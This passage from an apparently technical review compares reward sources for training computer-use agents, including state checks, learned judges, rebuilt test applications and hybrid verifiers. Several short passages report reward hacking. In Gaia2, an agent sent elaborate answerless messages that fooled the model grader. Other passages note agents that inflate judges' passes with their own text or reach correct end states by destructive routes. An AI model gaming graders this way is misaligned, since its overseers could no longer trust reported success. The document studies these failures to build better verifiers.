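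The effect of reward errors also depends on how they cluster. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped 10% of rewards in a programming task. The model's best score was 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.891 when they flipped whole groups of attempts at a time, and 0.864 when they flipped attempts individually. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but at a 10% error rate the correct groups still outnumber the reversed ones nine to one. However, they drew new errors each time a task came up, whereas a faulty state check repeats the same error.

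### Rewards from a judge

*ZeroGUI* provides direct evidence on learned judges in computer use. Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of runs by hand and used it to measure the precision and recall of several versions of a judge. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that it passed. They then trained a separate agent with each version of the judge and tested the agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC.

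| What the judge used | Precision | Recall | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's own text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with several votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The judge that recognised the most successes trained the worst agent. It often marked failed runs as successes because of what the agent had written. The best agent was trained with the judge that had the highest precision, although that judge missed almost half of the successes. These results agree with Rad and colleagues', but the differences in success rate are small, and the three judges differ in both precision and recall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

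The agents in this experiment trained less well but didn't collapse, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as confirmation that false positives destabilise training. With the best judge, more than a third of the rewards in the labelled sample were false, yet the full method raised an agent's score on OSWorld from 17.7% to 20.2%. Other judges have the same bias. *OSReward* (2026) tested a wide range of them on four platforms and found that their main fault was passing unfinished tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen.

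CUA-Gym's main runs don't show whether its agents would have learned less from a judge on the same tasks. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with OSWorld's tasks, training two small models in three domains with either OSWorld's own checks or one of three judges as the reward. OSWorld's checks then graded all the agents on separate test tasks.

| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
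|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checks | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

On average, SeekJudge beat the checks by 3.3 points (standard error 1.15), while the other two judges did worse than the checks by about two points. A good judge can therefore train an agent at least as well as a state check can, even when a state check grades the final test, but an ordinary judge may not.

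This doesn't show that SeekJudge's verdicts are more accurate than the checks. OSWorld's checks gave only a pass or a fail, while SeekJudge gave a graded score for the whole run and each step. CUA-Gym's rewards are graded too, so they might have worked better than OSWorld's checks. Each domain also had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and the standard error covers variation between training runs, not the choice of tasks. Agents trained on the checks did best on the training tasks and worse on new ones, which suggests they had partly memorised a small set. CUA-Gym's thousands of tasks make that less likely. A comparison at that scale would be more informative, but running a judge on every attempt would cost much more.

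### Different routes to the same state

Wang and colleagues concede that even a perfectly accurate state check can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

The diff in CUA-Gym's web applications compares only the starting state with the current one, so it doesn't show a deletion that the agent later reverses. Suppose the task is to correct one phone number in a shared list of 200 customers. One agent edits the cell, while another deletes the whole list and pastes in a corrected copy. The final states are identical, so both attempts get a reward of 1 and the same advantage, and training reinforces both. In real use, the second approach would briefly leave other users with an empty list, and a crash before the paste could lose the data.

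Training does indirectly affect the route an agent takes. CUA-Gym's agents have a limited number of steps, and during training they learned to combine several actions in one step, which made their runs 33–45% shorter. The step limit discourages long detours, but it would also favour deleting and replacing everything whenever that takes fewer steps than a careful edit.

One remedy is to include the history in the state. If the application keeps a log that the agent can't alter, the deletion stays on record and the reward program can penalise it. The check then depends partly on how the agent worked, so whoever writes it has to decide which wrong steps are harmful and which are ordinary mistakes the agent should be free to correct.

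The learned judge in CUA-Gym's second filter can't notice the deletion because it reads only the final screenshot. A judge that reads the whole trajectory could. Wan and colleagues had SeekJudge sort every step into one of nine classes, three of them harmful, and added the average step score to the reward. In the one setting where they tested this addition, it raised the test score from 33.6% to 38.8%. Those scores come from OSWorld's checks of the final state, so they don't show whether the agents also became less destructive during the task.

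## Rebuilt applications and the repair of their faults: Echoverse

An agent can learn the wrong behavior from a state check that reads the database correctly, if the application never let the agent reach the right state. This is a risk with imitation applications because coding agents write them quickly and nobody relies on them for real work.

Developers often have no better option than to rebuild an application, because email, banking and health records sit behind a login and nobody can reset a real account between attempts. Public websites are easier to reach but are also poor places to train agents. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 rebuilt websites, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live benchmark and that changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in another out of date.

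Microsoft's Echoverse, released in July 2026, rebuilds ten kinds of application, including a mail service, a bank, a code host and a lodging marketplace. The marketplace, EchoStay, has 23 database tables and 3,700 listings from a public Airbnb dataset. Two more environments each drill one skill, such as picking dates. After Microsoft trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate 21,009 successful runs by GPT-5.4, the trained model's average success rate on 14 test sets rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%.

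### Comparing a diff with a reference

Echoverse treats an application's database as its state and gives each run its own copy, so resetting only means making a fresh one. Whoever or whatever writes a task also queries the live database for the correct outcome, which becomes the reference. There are three kinds of task:

| Kind | Example | What the grader compares |
|---|---|---|
| Read | "How much are three nights at this cottage?" | the agent's answer and the reference answer |
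| Write | "Book it for four guests" | the state diff and the reference change |
| Read and write | "Book it and tell me the total" | both, and the lower score counts |

An agent that makes the right booking but reports the wrong total therefore scores 0.

A language model makes the final comparison. It receives the goal, the reference, and either the answer or the state diff, but never the trajectory or screenshots. The diff and the query show what the agent changed and what it should have changed, so the model only decides whether they match, whereas a judge that reads a whole run has to work out both. An agent can't pass by claiming to have made a booking that isn't in the database.

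Deciding whether a result matches the expected one still takes judgement. Microsoft's published prompt accepts $288 for $287.62 and counts that are close. It also accepts an answer that includes other information with the right value, so an agent that listed every plausible price might pass. For write tasks, the scoring guide gives 1 if all the required changes are present and 0 if none are, but it doesn't define a score for a run that makes only some of them, such as two of three.

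The comparison also allows extra changes, such as starring an email while marking it as read, so an agent that cancelled somebody else's booking while doing its task could pass. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of these environments with a stricter rule, which required the diff to match the intended change "and nothing else". The paper reports that this judge made fewer errors than one that reads whole runs on live sites, but gives no figures. Microsoft gives no error rate for Echoverse's judge either.

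### The guest count that kept its default

EchoStay's booking form has a control for the number of guests. A person can set it easily, but agents couldn't operate it reliably, and when they failed, it silently kept its default value.

Suppose the default is one guest and the task is to book for four. The agent tries to set the number, submits the form and gets a confirmation. The database now contains a booking for one guest, so the grader correctly marks it as wrong. But the diff doesn't show why, because it would be the same if the agent had forgotten to set the number.

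The failure would have been observable if the form had refused to continue until someone chose a number, or had reported that it hadn't registered the input. The agent could then have tried the keyboard or another button, and the log would have shown that the control was at fault. Instead, an agent that acted correctly got the same score as a careless one. Microsoft is concerned that an agent trained on such failures may learn to avoid features that work elsewhere because they were broken in its training environment.

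Repairing the control raised the share of these bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%, and recovered 15 of the 24 blocked tasks. Other applications had different faults:

| Application | Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoStay, lodging | guest count kept its default | 48% of bookings possible | 78% |
| EchoChat, team messaging | checker no longer matched the data | 34% of tasks gradable | 99% |
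| EchoForum, discussion forums | faulty interface and slow pages | 0 of 37 tasks solved | 36 of 37 |

Agents in EchoChat could complete a task correctly and still get no usable grade, because the checker no longer matched the database. As with the darktable fault in OpenComputer, a separate error message from the checker could have exposed the problem.

EchoForge, the code host, had a feature that worked in the backend but had no button. A test that called the backend directly would have passed, even though no agent using the screen could have used the feature. Microsoft therefore has its testing agents operate the interface as well as read the code and the database.

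### Sorting failures before training

A run can score 0 because of a fault in the agent, the environment, the task or the checker. Microsoft sends failed runs back to the software agents that originally tested the application. They examine whether the goal can be reached through the interface, whether the records named in the task exist, and whether the checker tested the right thing. A triage agent groups failures with a common cause and assigns each group to a layer: database, backend, interface, task text or checker. A repair agent then fixes that layer, tests the fix, and undoes it if something else has broken.

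A failure counts as the model's own only if the task survives this process. When the cause is unclear, Microsoft prefers to repair, because it considers withholding a task less harmful than teaching a wrong lesson. The repair agents may not weaken a task's goal to raise the pass rate, but they can make the interface easier to use, which could remove a difficulty that real sites have.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's trouble with a control is a reason to train the agent or to change the control. Microsoft built the date-picking environment because agents stall on unfamiliar calendars, but when agents had trouble with the guest-count control in EchoStay, it changed the control. A control is supposed to be changed only if the interface makes the goal impossible, yet people could set EchoStay's guest count. Microsoft doesn't report how often its triage agents attribute failures to the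 right layer.

*WorkRover* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled procedure for office tasks. Once diagnostics have ruled out a simple mistake by the agent, the system drafts one repair for each suspect part: the files and applications, the task, the software that runs it, and the checker. Four drafts give 16 combinations, including the one that changes nothing. The system discards combinations that conflict, replays the rest with the same agents, budgets and random seeds, and keeps the smallest valid repair. It does not treat a higher success rate or a better score from the repaired checker as proof that the repair worked, because a checker that passes everything would raise both.

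WorkRover's graders also return "invalid" when an infrastructure fault prevents a fair test, so the run counts neither for nor against the agent.

After Microsoft repaired EchoStay and trained a new model on the repaired version, success rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. But Microsoft evaluated each model on the test from its own version of EchoStay, so part of the rise may reflect tasks that the repair had made possible. Microsoft argues that the environment, tasks and checker change together and can't be tested separately. Even so, running the older model on the newer test would have shown how much of the gain came from the training.

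Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used outside tests that stayed the same. They had a language model generate 500 websites and found that only 48.6% of the tasks on them could be completed, compared with 94.8% after repair. They then trained the same very small model in different versions:

| Training environment | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
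| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The margins of error are two to three points, so repair clearly helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but the WebArena gain from repair alone could be chance. WebShop is a simulated shop, and MiniWoB++ is a set of short browser exercises. Both resemble the generated sites more than WebArena does.

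Zhang and colleagues also put individual faults back into repaired sites. Missing submit buttons and unreachable forms harmed learning most. Counting faults is a poor guide to what needs repair, because the most common kind, faulty content such as placeholder text, often did little harm when the agent could still finish the task.

### Why Microsoft also scored single steps

Checking the final database produces one result for a run that may contain 50 actions, so it doesn't show which actions helped. Most intermediate states are neither right nor wrong, because opening a listing or scrolling to a form changes no records.

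For its reinforcement learning run, Microsoft therefore added a learned judge that scores each step 0 or 1. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares the screenshot from before the action, with the click marked, to the next screenshot. A step scores 1 if it took effect and the following step builds on it. Repeats, errors, loops, aimless scrolling and stopping too early score 0. Microsoft prompts the judge to ignore the agent's account of what it did.

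The reward for a step is

R = R_run + R_step

where R_run is the result of the database comparison. Its advantage is R minus the average over every step of all eight attempts at the task. Unlike CUA-Gym's formula, this one doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Take a simplified group of two attempts with ten steps each. One succeeds with eight useful steps and two wasted ones, and the other fails with five of each. The 20 rewards add up to 23, so their average is 1.15:

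| Step | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, in the successful run | 2 | +0.85 |
| Wasted, in the successful run | 1 | −0.15 |
| Useful, in the failed run | 1 | −0.15 |
| Wasted, in the failed run | 0 | −1.15 |

If only the database result were used, every step in the successful run would have had an advantage of +0.5 and every step in the failed run −0.5. The step scores discourage wasted clicks even in a successful run, and they mostly avoid penalizing useful steps in a failed one.

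The step scores also bring back a judge's verdict, which Echoverse was built to avoid, and an agent might learn to look busy without finishing anything. To limit this, Microsoft scores the last step 0 if the outcome is wrong, whatever the judge decided, and subtracts a further 0.1 if the agent stops with a wrong outcome. The held-out tests ignore the step scores.

Training covered 353 tasks in five applications. The starting model had solved each task one, two or three times in four attempts. Success on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, or by 11 or 12 tasks. This is encouraging, but it is a single run. Microsoft reports no run without the step judge, so the gain could have come entirely from the database comparison.

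A program can sometimes score the steps instead. Zhang and colleagues split each task into conditions that code can test, such as reaching a required page or creating the right record, and reward the agent when more of them become true. The last row of their table shows the benefit. When they had a language model estimate progress from the page instead, it gave too much credit to runs in which the page looked plausible but hidden fields were wrong. A method from He and colleagues runs its checks before and after every turn. A turn that makes progress keeps at least half the credit, and the rest goes to earlier turns whose output it used, such as the one that read the table behind a calculation. With the same tasks and number of attempts, this method beat a reward for the whole run on all five of their benchmarks.

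Unlike these methods, Microsoft's judge doesn't need a person or model to break the task into conditions beforehand. It can also detect a click that did nothing.

### Cloning websites from screenshots: VeriEnv

Microsoft builds a few applications and keeps repairing them, while *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, March 2026) describes a system for building many. The system, VeriEnv, gives a coding agent screenshots of a real website and has it write a working copy with a database, a reset script and a Python library for reading the site's data. The coding agent then uses the copy in a browser, reports bugs and fixes them. VeriEnv produced 149 websites with 7,400 tasks.

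A language model writes each task along with a short program that works out the answer. One task on a copy of an apartment site is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and price of the cheapest. The program makes the same search through the Python library. If the program runs, the task is possible, and the agent's answer must contain the name and price it returns.

This makes the reference answer reliable as long as the data doesn't change, but many of the checks cover only the answer. On a copy of Best Buy, the agent has to sign in, save two products and report how many items are saved. The check requires the answer "2", which an agent could give without saving anything. In another task, the agent has to filter a pet adoption site to cats and report how many results appear, and the answer must include "2". If the match is a plain text search, "12" would also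 pass, as in WebArena.

Four graduate students reviewed 30 examples, two to each example. They found that 90% of the tasks could be done but only 76% of the checks were correct. The most common cause of incorrect checks was a reset that filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Rerunning the program that computed the answer exposes this fault. Chae and colleagues defend the 76% by arguing that their checks are deterministic and easy to audit. Those properties make errors easier to find but don't make the verdicts correct.

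Not every copy worked. Of 136 candidate sites, 39 failed, often because the coding agent hadn't written a script to start the server. Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful runs from the other 97, leaving out sites that appear in the tests:

| Model | WebArena-Lite, before | After | Online-Mind2Web, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
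| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.5% |

Online-Mind2Web runs on live websites, so the gains there suggest that agents carried over something they had learned on the copies. The gains were 16 and 29 tasks out of 220, as graded by a learned judge. The Llama model did almost as well on the live sites, at 24.1%, when trained instead on a collection of existing agent data, though that data overlaps with the benchmark's.

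### How faithful a copy has to be

Microsoft calls an environment deep if an agent can carry out every workflow its tasks need, from start to finish, and each one leaves a precise trace in the state. A booking site whose guest count doesn't work is shallow however many pages it has. To test whether depth matters, Microsoft trained one model on shallow copies of two websites and another on deep copies, then ran both on the real sites:

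| Live site | No copy | Shallow copy | Deep copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Each test had a few dozen tasks. If Allrecipes had 40, which would fit the percentages, the five-point drop is two tasks, so the evidence that shallow copies do harm is very weak. The Hugging Face gain is about six tasks out of 37. The deep copies also came with longer tasks, in which early actions affected later ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the application's quality from the effect of the tasks used for practice.

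Awadallah and colleagues ran a similar test on Allrecipes, Hugging Face, Apple and GitHub. Training on copies of the four sites raised success on the live ones from 73.4% to 83.4%, with gains on all four. The comparison model was trained on a little data on unrelated sites, so some of the gain may have come from more training data.

Echoverse's main model gained less on live sites, rising from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web. Those benchmarks mostly ask agents to find information on public pages, whereas Echoverse mostly asks them to change something behind a login. Microsoft also found that tripling the number of training runs in the same environments, from 6,400 to about 20,000, barely improved performance on live sites, while adding environments kept improving WebVoyager scores.

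*WebHarbor* found that coding agents couldn't judge by themselves how closely a copy matched the original site. In a pilot of 26 sites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing, and 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions. Volunteers therefore compared every copy with the original over two or three rounds. Automatic methods may be catching up. *WebAnything* (2026) rebuilds sites from their addresses without site-specific work, and in a blind comparison with WebHarbor on five sites, its copies won 12 of 14 times and tied the other two. *WebForge* (2026) adds nuisances that most copies leave out, including pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.

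WebHarbor also offers the most direct comparison between copies and the live web. An earlier project, OpenWebRL, had used reinforcement learning on live websites to train a model with 4 billion parameters. WebHarbor's developers started from the same checkpoint and used the same method, but trained on the copies. In both cases, GPT-4.1 set the reward by judging the agent's final answer.

| Test | Graded by | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
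|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live | learned judge | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live | learned judge | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, 226 tasks | WebArena's checks | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebHarbor, 306 tasks | scripted checks | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

Training on the copies worked at least as well as training on the live web on every test, which is good evidence that an agent can learn useful skills on them. The comparison on live sites is slightly imprecise because the figures for the other two models come from OpenWebRL's own earlier tests.

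The gains are large when a learned judge grades the tasks, but programmatic grading shows almost no gain. On WebHarbor's own tasks, training on copies raised the scripted score by less than a point, but the gain was six points, from 35.5% to 41.5%, when a judge graded the same tasks. Agents rewarded by a judge may learn to write answers that judges accept, or the scripted checks may reject valid solutions, which WebHarbor's developers acknowledge can happen. The types of task also differ, since the live benchmarks mostly involve looking things up. Training the same model on the same copies with the scripted checks as the reward would help distinguish these explanations.

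## Code checks combined with a model's verdict: Agent World Model, Gaia2 and VeriCUA

In Echoverse, the language model only compares a state diff or an answer with a reference. Some designers think a state check should instead supply evidence, which a model reads together with the trajectory before reaching a verdict.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for this position and test it in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 everyday applications for less than a dollar each, with ten tasks per application and a check for every task. Each application has a database and about 35 tools, but no screens.

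### A check that returns facts

One task in a music application is to find "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The check opens the database from before the run and the one from after it, then returns:

- whether the playlist and the song exist;
- how many songs the playlist contained before and after;
- which songs are new;
- whether "Blinding Lights" is one of them.

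It doesn't return a pass or a fail. GPT-5 receives these facts, a written description of success and failure, and the trajectory. It then chooses one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | the agent took the required steps and the database confirms it | 1 |
| Partially Completed | the agent made progress but didn't finish | 0.1 |
| Agent Error | the agent made a mistake, such as using invalid values | 0 |
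| Environment Error | the software blocked the agent, for example with a server error | 0 |

The prompt warns GPT-5 that the check's output may be empty or wrong and that it shouldn't rely on it completely.

The last verdict exists because generated software is unreliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 100 of the applications, it reported bugs in 83 and judged that the bugs blocked 11.5% of the tasks. About 4% of training runs hit an environment error.

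But the reward makes little use of the distinction. An environment error avoids the −1 penalty for a malformed tool call but still earns 0, the same as an agent error. If other attempts at the task succeed, the attempt that the server interrupted scores below the group's average, and training discourages its actions. WorkRover's "invalid" verdict avoids this by not counting the run.

### The argument against code alone

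Wang and colleagues argue that code alone can judge whether a task succeeded only if designers can specify success completely and the state always reveals it. They consider both assumptions fragile, because even real services have temporary faults and half-finished operations. They also point out that the checks in benchmarks such as WebArena had to be corrected after publication.

That history is at least as good an argument for improving the code checks. WebArena Verified reduced false negatives with better checks and removed the language model from the grader. XLANG Lab also repaired OSWorld mostly by changing its code.

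The experiment is better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with three different rewards. In the model-only version, a judge read the trajectory. In the code-only version, a program examined the database and the final answer and gave 1 or 0. The combined version was the one described above. They tested the agents on τ²-bench and two other outside benchmarks, BFCLv3, which tests function calling, and MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers. The rows for untrained models come from the paper's main results:

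| Model size | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, any of four | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | untrained | 54.9 | 15.8 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| | model only | 51.9 | 15.7 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| | code only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 32.0 | 6.2 |
| | combined | 64.5 | 22.6 | 43.9 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | untrained | 53.8 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 6.7 |
| | model only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 52.5 | 10.6 |
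| | code only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 52.9 | 5.6 |
| | combined | 65.9 | 33.5 | 55.4 | 11.2 |
| 14 billion | untrained | 61.3 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| | model only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 55.8 | 10.6 |
| | code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 53.6 | 8.4 |
| | combined | 70.2 | 39.0 | 57.2 | 12.3 |

The combined reward came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied for first in the other. It was the only reward that improved on the untrained model every time. Some of the margins are tiny. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, so at 8 billion parameters the combined reward leads the judge by a single task. Its leads on BFCLv3 and τ²-bench are mostly much larger.

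The reward based on code alone beat the model-only reward in only four of the 12 comparisons, though Wang and colleagues describe it as an improvement. In five of the 12, the agent was worse after training than before.

This is good evidence for combining code checks with a model's verdict. It is weaker evidence that code checks aren't enough on their own, because the code was largely untested. The model that wrote each check saw the task and the starting database, but had no correct end state to test the check on. In contrast, CUA-Gym tests each reward on a finished goal state, and OpenComputer's checks went through a round of repairs.

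The combined reward also gave partial credit, but the code-only reward did not. A code-only reward with partial credit and tested checks would have been a fairer baseline.

Wang and colleagues also tested how consistently models judge the same trajectory. They had three models grade 100 trajectories five times each, with access to the check's output. GPT-5.1 gave the same pass or fail verdict all five times on 90.8% of trajectories, and an open Qwen model did so on 76.3%. A judge can repeat the same mistake five times, so this consistency, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of reliability, doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. The error rates of the three rewards remain unknown without human verdicts on those runs.

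### Three runs

The paper illustrates its argument with three runs. In the first, the agent had to summarise the bids on an item, and both the code check and the model judge found that it had done so correctly.

In the second case, the agent tried to create a routine and the application malfunctioned. The database was the same before and after, so a check that required a change would have failed the run. The judge passed it, concluding from the trajectory that the request had succeeded without needing a change. That verdict was right only if the routine already existed, in which case a check for its presence would also have passed the run.

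In the third run, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. The code check showed that the original event hadn't changed, which a judge could have missed because every later call succeeded. Only the second run therefore supports adding a model's verdict to the code check, and a better check might have handled that run alone.

### Exact values for code, free text for a model: Gaia2

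Meta's Gaia2 uses a model to judge only what code cannot compare exactly. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps. Time passes while the agent thinks, and messages arrive without warning. For each scenario, annotators recorded which write actions (actions that change something) a correct run needs. The agent can take any number of read actions.

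The verifier compares the agent's write actions with the recorded ones:

1. The agent must have used each write tool exactly as many times as the annotators did.
2. Values such as the ID of the email being answered must be identical.
3. For free text, such as the body of that email, a language model decides whether the agent's version is equivalent.
4. Each action must come after the actions it depends on. If the scenario sets a delay, the action may be up to five seconds early or 25 seconds late.

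The run passes only if every recorded action has a match. This rule fails the agent from the CUA-Gym section that deletes a shared contact list and pastes in a corrected copy, because the deletion is an extra write action. But it also fails an agent that moves a meeting to 11:00, notices the mistake and changes it to 10:00. WorkBench is designed to let harmless corrections like that pass. The verifier also fails an agent that sends the right message through the wrong one of the phone's two messaging apps. Annotators therefore have to word each request so that only one set of actions is correct.

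Froger and colleagues labelled 450 runs by hand. The verifier's verdicts matched 98% of the labels, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. When the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the runs alone, given all the actions and all the rules, agreement fell to 72% and precision to 0.53. These figures imply that roughly a third of the runs were successes, so the model alone passed about a third of the failed runs, while the combined verifier passed fewer than 1%.

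The labels recorded the verdict that the verifier was supposed to give, so the 98% measures how faithfully it applies its rules, not whether a user would have been happy with the result. Llama 3.3 is a weak judge by current standards, but dividing the work between code and a model seems to matter more than the choice of model. The verifier still agreed with 96% of the labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 handled the text.

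When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to exploit the part of it that relies on a model. *ARE* (2025), the paper on Gaia2's platform, had already reported the problem. It arose in search scenarios, where the agent's only write action is its message to the user. The exact comparisons can check almost nothing there, so the reward depends on the model. The agent sent elaborate messages that contained no real answer but led the model to accept them.

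The designers added another model-based check, which assesses the style of a message regardless of the task. It stopped the exploit in later experiments, but because it also relies on a model's judgement, a different kind of message might still get past it.

### Requirements that leave no record in the state

Sometimes the user cares about how the agent worked. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that must track a user's spending and update a savings report. One criterion is that the assistant checked the user's Chase account before reporting a total. The finished report can't show whether it did, even if the total is right, but the record of tool calls can.

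The verifier, Sauron, reads both the final state and the trajectory. One model looks for evidence and proposes specific claims, each with a pointer to its source. A program checks a claim such as "the savings goal is $20,000" by comparing the number with the stored value. When a claim is about what a passage means, a separate model checks it using only the claim and the passage. Sauron rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

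Sanayei and colleagues tested it on 2,586 criteria that people had labelled for 100 runs. They scored each verifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding unmet criteria:

| Verifier | What it reads | Criteria about the process | Criteria about the outcome | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | state and trajectory | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | state | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
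| Archipelago | changes in state | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | the agent's response | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | state and trajectory | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The trajectory helped most with criteria about the process. But access to it was not enough, because Agent-as-a-Judge could read the same two sources and came last. All five methods are learned judges, so the table doesn't compare Sauron with hand-written checks. Checks of the final state can't judge criteria about the process, however well they are written, but only about one criterion in six (411 of 2,586) was of this kind.

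### Looking before writing the check: VeriCUA

In Agent World Model, a model writes the checks for a known database. A grader for arbitrary software must first find where the software keeps its state. In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google and the University of Hong Kong, a model does this after the agent has finished.

VeriCUA first explores the machine to find which folders, databases and tables the application uses. It then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and writes small read-only checks for each, looking in two different places if possible. For a saved note, it might read the file and also look at the screen. Some checks end with an exact comparison and others with a question to a model.

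VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn the findings into a verdict. The agent's own report that it finished can guide where to look, but can't confirm that a requirement was met. A reading from stored data can confirm it, while ruling that a requirement was not met takes two separate pieces of evidence. If the findings don't settle whether a requirement was met, VeriCUA abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared it with two simpler graders. One was a vision judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot. The other was a model that wrote one script per task and ran it once. The tests covered phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop software (OSWorld) and scientific programs (ScienceBoard), and all three graders used Gemini 3 Flash.

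| Environment | Measure | Vision judge | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | accuracy | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| | false-positive rate | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | accuracy | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| | false-positive rate | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | accuracy | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| | false-positive rate | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

VeriCUA abstained on 18% of the AndroidWorld runs, 22% of the OSWorld runs and 30% of the ScienceBoard runs. The table counts abstentions as fails. On the remaining runs, its accuracy was 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6%, respectively.

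Accuracy overstates how well these graders work, because most runs failed. On ScienceBoard, 76.3% did, so a grader that marked every run as a failure would be more accurate than the vision judge and nearly as accurate as the script. Youden's J, the measure from the training section that accounts for both kinds of error, is 0.55 for VeriCUA and 0.51 for the script on ScienceBoard, and 0.57 and 0.52 on OSWorld. VeriCUA's advantage comes mainly from avoiding false positives. It misses more real successes than the script in both environments, but that is a sensible trade for training on hard tasks, where false positives do the most damage.

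### What careless code is worth

On OSWorld, the generated script had full access to the machine, while the vision judge was given just the last screenshot. The script was right about only nine more of the 361 runs than the judge.

Much of this comes from how the script was written. A model wrote it from the instruction and some general facts about the device, without checking how the application stored its data. The model didn't have the trajectory or the state before the run, and nobody tested the script. Such a script can easily search the wrong place, as OpenComputer's verifier did with darktable's tags, and report that correct work is missing.

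Sun and colleagues measured all three graders against the benchmarks' own checks, which are careful code that people wrote and repaired over several years. Because the experiment takes its right answers from that code, the results are not evidence against state checks in general. They show that reading the state helps a program little unless the program specifies what to look for.

Those official checks have faults too. VeriCUA passed 28 OSWorld runs that the benchmark had failed, and by Sun and colleagues' count the benchmark was wrong about 18 of them. Counting VeriCUA's verdicts on those 18 as correct would raise its accuracy to about 84%, though the other graders' accuracy might rise as well.

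VeriCUA also relied on code for many of its verdicts. It reached a verdict on 45% of the AndroidWorld runs when it could only look at the screen and on 82% with code, with three false positives in both cases. In one run, the agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. Both simpler graders passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media database.

When VeriCUA judges recordings and can't inspect the machine, its advantage over a single call to the same model is larger on hard cases. VeriCUA agreed with 87.2% of the human labels in OSReward, compared with 87.0% for the single call. On the 284 hardest recordings, it agreed with 70.4%, compared with 57.0%. A single call to Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 69.7% of the labels on the hardest recordings and 89.7% overall, so a stronger model can largely replace VeriCUA's procedure for recordings.

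### Verdicts with evidence that can be replayed

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, describes a verifier that returns its verdict with a test anyone can rerun, which makes the verdict easier to correct. The team tested the verifier mainly on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work on a command line.

One model breaks the agent's work into claims. Another writes the conditions for success from the task and some information about the starting files. It doesn't see the agent's account, so the agent can't redefine the goal as something easier. A critic looks for conditions that are missing or too strict. Other models then choose a test for each condition, run it and review the result. A program computes the verdict by fixed rules. A test that crashes doesn't count as evidence, and the verifier can reject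 a run only on conclusive evidence.

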